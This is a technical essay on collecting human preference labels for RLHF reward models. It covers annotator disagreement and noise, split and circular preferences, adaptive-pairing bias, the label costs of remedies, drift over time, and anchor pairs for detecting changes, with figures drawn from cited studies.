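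Inconsistent labelling can also skew in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were on average 13 points lower than the other half's. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This pattern may partly be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

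### Groups that look like a tie

Suppose half the labellers prefer response A 90% of the time and the other half prefer B 90% of the time. A randomly chosen labeller picks each response with probability 50%, so a rule that selects the pair closest to 50% will keep selecting this pair for labelling, as it would the two poems.

The knowledge gradient wastes less money because it depends on the remaining uncertainty about the average gap. With a prior variance of 1, it falls from 0.28 for the first label to 0.015 after 40 evenly split labels. By then the team has learned only that neither response wins overall. In the same probit units, a 90% preference is a gap of 1.28, so giving each user the response their group prefers would raise the average score by 0.64. A model with one score per response leaves out this gain.

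The team can tell a split from a tie by asking the same people twice. In a true tie, a person's two answers match 50% of the time. In the split, they match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Asking thirteen people twice, for 26 labels, gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second question should use a new pair with the same contrast, so nobody repeats a remembered answer. One label per person can't reveal the split, however many people take part, because two different people agree half the time in both cases.

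People often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labellers favoured different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced most of them to taste or unclear prompts. Different preferences about length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

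These rates don't prove that the disagreement lasts. If four people each independently picked the better response 88% of the time, they would disagree on 40% of pairs. People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, in which users score chatbot responses out of 100, and found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 29% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 15 points. Some of the apparent disagreement between people must therefore come from noise in each person's own ratings.

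Annotators may also disagree in ways that repeat questions can't expose. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both can answer consistently for months while judging different things. Collecting more labels wouldn't fix this, but clearer instructions would.

A neural reward model may predict a clear winner even when annotators are split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted winners about as decisively on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even after training on every individual label. A selection rule that relies on such a model could treat a divided pair as settled and never select it again.

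*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when labels depend on something the model can't see, such as who gave them, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of beating another one from the pool. Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, an admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for poor students because most of its users are well off. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing that information and 20% gain 10, including it raises the average by 1.2, but four out of five labels will favour leaving it out.

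The knowledge gradient can't resolve this, because calculating the value of a label requires a definition of the best decision. Liu and colleagues list average utility, a utility for each subgroup, a personal utility, and a robust combination as possible objectives. Labels on the divided pair have little value if the goal is the best average response, but they have high value if the system can adapt to each user.

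### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses from best to worst as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no set of scores for the responses can reproduce all three majority preferences.

With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gives the responses equal scores. If the team labels only A against B and B against C, the model estimates a score gap of 0.69 for each pair. The gaps add up, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two thirds of people prefer C. Even if A against C gets a tenth of the labels, the model gives A a 68% chance of beating C. Leaving out a different pair would make a different response rank first.

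A selection rule can cause this gap in the data. After enough labels on the first two pairs, A against C is settled under the posterior, so the knowledge gradient is zero for the only comparison that would reveal the circle.

One person's preferences can also be circular if different pairs bring different qualities to mind. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds test cases of this kind from existing ratings. For example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. These cases show that circular preferences are possible, but not how often people have them.

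Most of the available measurements concern language-model judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared long answers to the same question and found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Those figures don't apply to people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of coherent orderings can explain a language model's apparently inconsistent choices, much as the three groups do here.

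A raw cycle rate is also a poor test of human labels. Random answers produce a cycle in 25% of triples, and the Bradley-Terry model produces cycles in 13% of triples if the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and each pair gets one noisy label. A better test is whether cycles run in one direction more often than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle A-B-C-A is exactly as likely as its reverse. In the three-group example, with a different random labeller for each pair, A-B-C-A appears 30% of the time and its reverse 4%.

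Majority cycles become more likely with more responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how the probability of a cycle depends on the numbers of labellers and responses. In the simplest case, where three people rank three responses at random, a cycle appears 5.6% of the time. Thirty responses contain 4,060 triples, so about 226 would be cyclic at that rate. Real labellers agree about many bad responses, which should make cycles rarer.

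Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model needs to order responses correctly but doesn't need to reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities. That helps when the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong, but cyclic preferences have no correct order. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead models the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately. Once the cyclic part matters, "the highest-scoring response" has no clear meaning, so the team would need another objective for the knowledge gradient, such as a response's average chance of beating the rest of the pool.

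*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps the Bradley-Terry model and collects more labels for examples similar to those the reward model predicts wrongly or with low confidence, where cycles and near-ties tend to occur. It then corrects or gives less weight to labels that conflict with a reward model trained on human-verified data. This works if the conflicts are mistakes, but if they come from groups with different tastes, it removes one group's preferences from the data.

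### When past answers decide the next pair

Choosing pairs from past answers makes the data depend on earlier results, but this differs from dependence among the judgements. The posterior is proportional to

prior × P(label 1 | scores, pair 1) × P(pair 2 | label 1) × P(label 2 | scores, pair 2) × …

The probability of choosing pair 2 depends on the first label, which the team has seen, and not on the unknown scores, so it cancels out when the team updates its beliefs. If the likelihood is correct, the team can update as though it had fixed the list of pairs in advance. This would not hold if labellers skipped pairs they found difficult, because the skips would carry information about the scores.

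Adaptive pairing can distort other statistics. In school assessment, adaptive comparative judgement matches essays of similar estimated quality, and examiners judge the result by its scale separation reliability, the share of variation in the estimated scores that reflects real differences. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing inflates this figure, which could exceed 0.8 even when the judgements were random.

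Suppose all essays are equally good, but by luck X wins 60% of its comparisons with average essays, Y wins 60% against X, and Z wins 60% against Y. The three leads add up to 1.2 log-odds, so the fitted model predicts that Z will beat an average essay 77% of the time. Adaptive pairing encourages such chains by matching winners with winners. When a rule such as KG-SSR picks pairs to increase a similar reliability measure, a high value of that measure is therefore not proof that the ranking is right.

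Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, report that the finding led one assessment company to make its pairing less adaptive and another to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. They think this gives up real savings, because better estimation can remove most of the bias. The usual correction moves each item's number of wins towards half, by

0.3 × (1 − 2 × win rate)

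For an item that wins 90% of its comparisons with random opponents, this correction subtracts 0.24 of a win. Adaptive pairing gives the same item stronger opponents. If it then wins only 60%, the correction shrinks to 0.06, just when the most correction is needed. An alternative uses the item's predicted chance of beating all the other items, which doesn't depend on which opponents it faced. In simulations with 100 items and 20 comparisons each, this was the only one of four corrections that worked well under adaptive pairing. A bootstrap method, which estimates the bias by simulation, removed most of the remaining bias. Both methods take extra computing time but require no extra labels.

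A wrong likelihood is more serious, because no such correction repairs it. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out that an active learner uses its model both to choose and to interpret its data. Their upper bound on prediction error grows with the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. If medical prompts make up 20% of use but only 2% of the selected pairs, that ratio is at least 10. Using a fifth of the labelling budget for pairs drawn at random from the target prompts limits the ratio to 5. Tang and colleagues' selection rule adds a term for representative data and another for data likely to offset the model's error, and it outperformed rules based on information alone.

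Assuming noisier labels also helps. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that this bias affects models less when they allow for more variable observations. A team could count each of the 40 correlated labels as a fifth of a label. But the knowledge gradient may then skip useful close pairs, as in Wu and Gardner's Levy test.

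Labels may be most fragile for close pairs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between responses and then sometimes showed them the rejected response as though they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. The swaps came after the choice, so the original labels may have been good, but people who didn't notice a swap probably had only a weak preference.

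Wu also reversed labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data before training reward models. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners changed 23% of the smaller model's preferences. Reversing the closest 30% changed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random. This test is harsher than ordinary carelessness, which would not consistently reverse every close pair. When Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of simulated judgements with random choices at moderate noise, their rankings hardly got worse. Mistakes that all point the same way do not cancel as independent ones partly do, so they accumulate in the close pairs that many selection rules favour.

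### What the remedies cost in labels

The simplest way to reduce the effect of personal taste is to limit the number of labels per person. The table shows what is needed to match 40 independent labels when the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.1.

| Labels per person | Labels needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 44 | 22 |
| 5 | 56 | 12 |
| 10 | 76 | 8 |
| 40 | 196 | 5 |

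Reducing the limit from 40 labels to 5 saves 140 labels and requires seven more people. This is clearly worthwhile with crowdworkers, but recruiting and training additional lawyers or physicians may cost more than the labels saved.

A team can also address the same problem in the model, instead of the schedule, by adding annotator effects. Each person j gets a set of deviations u_j from the average weights η, and the score gap that person perceives becomes (η + u_j)·z, where z is again the difference in features. The posterior for η then stays suitably wide when one person supplies most of the labels. With 4,096 features and 50 labellers, there would be 204,800 deviations, so the team would have to restrict them to a few features, such as length and formatting.

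Learning one person's taste takes many labels. If the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.1, each person must give nine labels before half the variation in people's observed rates reflects taste instead of chance, and 36 before 80% does. A low limit on labels per person therefore makes individual tastes hard to learn. A team that only needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty about the average can still keep the limit low, because it only needs to know how much tastes vary between people.

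A simpler version gives each person a single number that multiplies every score gap, as in several models that Liu and colleagues review. This accounts for carelessness but not for the two groups, because a person who prefers B in the divided pair would need a negative number, which would also reverse their preference between the two rice answers.

Group models, also called mixture models, represent the split directly. They need at least two labels per person on related pairs. In the 90% example, one label identifies a person's group with probability 90%, and two matching labels raise this to 99%. Separate reward models for two equal groups would need about twice as many labels as one model, though the models can share most of their weights if the groups have mostly the same tastes. Small groups cost more to model because, if a group makes up a tenth of the labellers, random recruitment means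 paying for ten labels to get one from that group.

Zhang and colleagues try something less ambitious. Their model predicts a spread of rewards for each response instead of a single number. It was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Given one of each, the probability that it ranked the divided pair as more contested was 0.16 higher. But it learned from datasets with several labels per pair. One of these, MultiPref, has about 40,000 labels on 10,000 pairs, and the same money could have bought one label on each of 40,000 pairs.

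Having several people label the same pair reduces both noise and the effect of personal taste. Broukhim and colleagues measured the reliability of text ratings on a scale where 1 means the choice of rater has no influence. One person's ratings scored 0.24, and the average of about nine people's scored 0.74. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take 28 people or more. With nine labels per pair, a budget of 2,500 labels covers only 277 pairs, so repeating labels for every pair makes sense for a test set but rarely for training.

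Asking the original labellers again about a sample of 100 pairs takes far fewer labels, only 4% of a 2,500-label budget, and shows how consistent they are. Chen and colleagues never show a worker the same pair twice. This avoids remembered answers, but it means they can't tell whether workers disagree about a pair or see it as a tie. The repeats are most useful where the first preference was slight. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again after three days, their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

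The last remedy is to choose the labeller along with the pair, which Liu and colleagues describe as maximising one score over all combinations of pair and labeller. In the length example, a new person's label provides 27 times as much information as a forty-first label from the same person, so the choice of person can matter more than the choice of pair. This method requires more computation, since 435,000 pairs and 50 labellers make almost 22 million combinations.

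The team also has to find out who is reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency between annotators, so a questionnaire about those traits won't identify the reliable ones. Telling someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who guesses takes about 16 pairs with known answers, or 800 labels for 50 people. Measuring each person's agreement with the majority would save those labels, but it would make consistent members of a minority group look careless, and the rule would stop selecting them.

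## What if judgements or responses change during collection?

Changes in the labellers, the policy and the reward model each need a different repair. If the labellers have changed, an old label may record a preference that people no longer hold. If the policy has changed, the label is still correct but applies to responses that the policy no longer generates. If only the reward model has changed, the label is still valid, but the covariance computed from it is out of date.

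Crowdsourced ranking avoids much of this because its list of items stays fixed. A reward-model team that receives labels weekly and retrains its models between deliveries may face all three changes at once.

### Which step each change breaks

A change in the labellers can make the averaging over the two possible labels inaccurate. If the model of their choices is correct, the current expected belief equals the weighted average of the possible beliefs after the next label. For the close pair with mean scores of 0.2 and 0, a win for A moves the expected gap to 1.04 and a win for B moves it to −0.81. The model gives A a 54.6% chance of winning, so the weighted average is 0.2, the same as the current gap.

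Suppose new guidelines require labellers to mark down unrequested advice, which A contains, and A's real chance of winning drops to 40%. The calculation has then given the two outcomes the wrong weights, and with the right ones the average is −0.07. If the team fits one set of scores to labels from before and after the change, the scores will mix two standards.

Fatigue can add noise to labels without changing the labellers' preferences. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the value of a label on the close pair falls from 0.37 to 0.23. Practice may reduce the noise, but it may also change what labellers look for.

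A change in the policy affects the decision whose value the rule calculates. In the earlier example, a label about safety warnings was worth 254 because the available responses differed in that feature for 900 prompts. If the team trains the policy until both responses include a warning for 800 of those prompts, the same label is worth only 28, even though nobody's opinion of warnings has changed.

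Statisticians call it covariate shift when the responses change but the probability of preferring one given response to another stays the same. This shift can still make a reward model less accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the problem to the reward model being only an approximation of human preferences. Training finds the best approximation for the labelled responses, but that approximation may be poor for the responses that the policy generates later.

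Retraining the reward model invalidates the update because it can change what each feature represents. Suppose the team has a precise estimate of the weight on warnings, with a variance of 0.04, and an imprecise estimate of the weight on rhyme, with a variance of 1. In an extreme case, retraining swaps the two features' positions. The old covariance then assigns the large variance to warnings, so the rule selects another pair that tests warnings instead of one that tests rhyme. The team can recompute the covariance after each retraining with little computation, since 2,500 labels involve at most 5,000 responses.

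### What drift does to labels bought early

Suppose a score gap has a variance of 1, and a set of labels cuts the variance to 0.5. Preferences then drift, which adds 0.1 to the variance each round. After five rounds the variance is 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1, so the team is as uncertain about the gap as it was before collecting the labels.

A rule that assumes stationary judgements still uses a variance of 0.5. If A leads by an estimated 0.6, this rule gives another label a value of zero, because one label couldn't reverse the lead. With the correct variance of 1, the label's value is 0.056. The stationary rule therefore undersamples the pairs that were settled first, which have had the most time to change.

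The early labels still reduce uncertainty, since the variance would be 1.5 without them. If drift is equally likely to go either way, the response that people preferred at the start is still the better choice. A team that began with no favourite gains 0.28 on average from the early labels, even if it chooses five rounds later. If it instead collects the same amount of evidence just before choosing, it gains 0.38 on average, because those labels also reflect the drift.

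Early labels lose value when preferences tend to return to a long-run average. If each round adds a variance of 0.1 but the total variance of an unlabelled gap stays at 1, the gain from the early labels falls from 0.28 to 0.22 after five rounds.

It therefore makes sense to label steadier preferences first, such as those about factual accuracy, and to save some of the budget for preferences likely to drift, perhaps those about tone or length. The team can't postpone everything, because it needs early labels to train the first policy and to choose later pairs.

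### How much do people's judgements drift?

The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among returning voters, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so voter turnover alone can't explain the trend.

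Relative choices were much steadier. During 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of votes for a single answer showed no trend. This is reassuring for Bradley-Terry training, which uses only relative choices. The rise matters more for a team that collects absolute grades or discards pairs when labellers reject both responses. However, the stronger model's share did fall in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, and opposite changes in different pairs could have cancelled out in the 2024 average.

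Relative choices were less stable in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), where 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each participant completed three to five sessions within two weeks. When they saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

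Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. A team can't tell from their choices alone whether they were tired or had settled on what mattered to them. It would want to ignore the effects of fatigue but learn from a settled view, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The closest evidence on model responses is the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its ten participants preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. Noise alone, without any drift in preferences, could explain the overall rate, because people who independently pick the better response 80% of the time would also repeat their choice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Separating drift from noise requires repeats at both short and long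 intervals.

Some changes happen within a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found that only nine of the 2,571 workers in an image-labelling dataset lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions despite passing its attention checks. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases correctly identified fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

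Other changes happen between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled a writing habit in research papers. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which came on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so a check for fatigue within sessions would have missed the change.

None of these studies followed paid labellers as they compared the same model responses over months. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many labellers' judgements in the same direction, but acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

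They calculate that even a small shift could matter. If 20% of labels come from people whose chance of preferring the warmer response is 15 percentage points higher, the overall chance rises from 50% to 53%. This raises the fitted score gap by 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the warmer response by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3.

### Does the reward model fall behind the policy?

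Ackermann and colleagues tested this with labels from a fixed, larger reward model, so preferences stayed constant by design. In a small two-dimensional example, the trained reward model quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell.

Their remedy reuses the old labels. When retraining the reward model, they give each labelled pair the weight

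w = π(A)·π(B) / (π₁(A)·π₁(B))

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the one that wrote the responses. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more.

The weights can become very uneven. If 50 of 1,000 pairs have weight 100 and the rest have weight 1, the set carries about as much information as 71 equally weighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

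On a summarisation task, their method raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels. Reweighting may account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%, but keeping the old reward model and measuring the penalty from a more recent policy was enough to reach 67.5%.

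Fresh labels are a more direct solution. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses to 1,000 prompts, a fixed reward model labelled them, and the researchers retrained the policy and a separate reward model. Training that reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest round or a mixed sample of constant size. Old labels can therefore remain useful when preferences don't change. The pooled set was also up to four times as large, which may explain much of its advantage. Gains shrank after about three rounds.

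A changing policy doesn't always make the reward less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used 25,600 answers from a changing policy to test a reward that estimates the chance that an answer is correct. The average gap between its estimates and the actual success rate was about 7 points and stayed flat throughout training. These tasks had an answer key, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

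The evidence on fresh and old preference labels is therefore almost entirely simulated. A team can collect some evidence of its own by testing each new reward model separately on old responses and on the current policy's responses, much as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) does.

### Letting scores vary and discounting old labels

Bradley-Terry scores can change over time. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an earlier version of the model in which the scores follow a Gaussian process. A simpler approach is to increase the variance of each score gap by a fixed amount, q, after each round. The knowledge gradient then uses the larger variance, so pairs that had seemed settled can be selected again.

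Suppose each round of labels provides as much information as one numerical reading with a noise variance of 1, and q is 0.1. The variance after each round then settles at 0.27, whereas it would keep falling towards zero if judgements were stationary.

In the long run, the same calculation discounts old labels by 27% per round, which leaves them with 21% of their original weight after five rounds. With q at 0.01, the discount is only about 10% per round. If the team sets q too high, it throws away good evidence and buys labels on pairs that are still settled.

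*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies discounting to DPO. The discounted version outperformed ordinary DPO when preferences in the data changed strongly and matched it when they barely changed. The changes were artificial, so the tests don't show which discount suits human labellers.

If only the policy has changed, the old labels are still correct and discounting them is a mistake. The results from Wolf and colleagues also favour keeping them. If the guidelines have changed, a uniform discount is too crude. For example, when new instructions concern only citations, the team can increase the variance of the citation weight without changing its estimate of the accuracy weight.

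### Anchor pairs

The team has to know what changed to choose a remedy, and anchor pairs can help. These are saved pairs, each with a fixed prompt and two fixed responses, that the team mixes into each round without marking them as repeats. Since the responses can't have changed, a consistent shift in people's choices points to the labellers or their instructions.

| People's choices on anchors | Reward model's predictions on anchors | Its accuracy on fresh pairs | Likely change |
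|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Responses or prompts |
| Shift | Steady | Usually falls | Labellers or guidelines |
| Steady | Shift | May rise or fall | Reward model |

The table includes prompts because a change in user requests can be mistaken for a change in the responses. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) produced unreliable Bradley-Terry rankings when the mix of prompts changed and older models dropped out of the comparisons. If several things have changed at once, the team can estimate the labellers' shift from the anchors, correct for it, and then check how many errors remain on fresh pairs.

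Arena's data allow a version of this test, although they weren't collected for it. The study of Arena votes used unchanged models as references. For each model, it estimated the monthly shift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting this shift reduced the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19. Saved pairs of responses should be a stricter reference, because Arena's unchanged models still received new prompts.

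Anchors should include both close and clear pairs, because clear pairs can catch guessing but not a change in taste. If people's standards shift by 0.3 in favour of A, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 57% in a tied pair, but only from 98.2% to 98.7% in a pair with a gap of 4. If labellers instead start guessing on 20% of pairs, A's chance stays at 50% in the tied pair but falls from 98% to 89% in the clear one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a related way of checking whether annotators are making an effort.

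The cost depends on how small a shift the team wants to detect. Suppose each anchor compares a long answer with a short one, and the long answers' win rate rises from 50% to 60%. With different labellers in each round, detecting this takes about 390 anchor labels per round. If the same people return and switch sides on 32% of pairs, about 250 repeats are enough. At the earlier prices for lawyers' labels, those repeats cost $1,000 to $8,000. Detecting a 20-point shift takes about 60 repeats, which cost $240 to $1,920.

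A team with a $10,000 budget can therefore afford to check for large shifts but not small ones. These figures assume independent labels, and would be higher if each person's answers were correlated because they reflect that person's taste. Returning labellers may also remember the anchors, so the team should leave several days between repeats, swap the order of the responses and replace some anchors each round.

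### Choosing pairs in rounds

Working in rounds keeps the calculation up to date. Each round, the team first generates responses with the current policy, retrains the reward model on all the labels the team still trusts, and rebuilds the covariance. It then adds any drift variance and chooses the next pairs. Old pairs can stay in the pool, but the team should value them by how much labelling them would improve decisions about current responses.

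Collecting labels in more rounds keeps the pairs fresher but requires more retraining and more waiting for labellers. The rule also can't account for how one round's labels will change the responses available in the next. Using most of the budget in the first round is therefore risky, even if every pair in that round has a high knowledge gradient.

Some labels in each round should go to pairs drawn at random from the current policy's responses. This forced exploration helps estimates converge. It also helps detect changes, because it shows how well the reward model predicts labels for typical pairs.

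If 100 of the 1,000 labels in a round are for randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model predicts 70% of those labels correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is 4.6 percentage points. The team would usually notice a 20-point fall between rounds but could easily miss a 5-point one. A feature that matters in only 5% of pairs would matter in about five of the random pairs, so the team would have to combine several rounds to spot a change in how people judge it.
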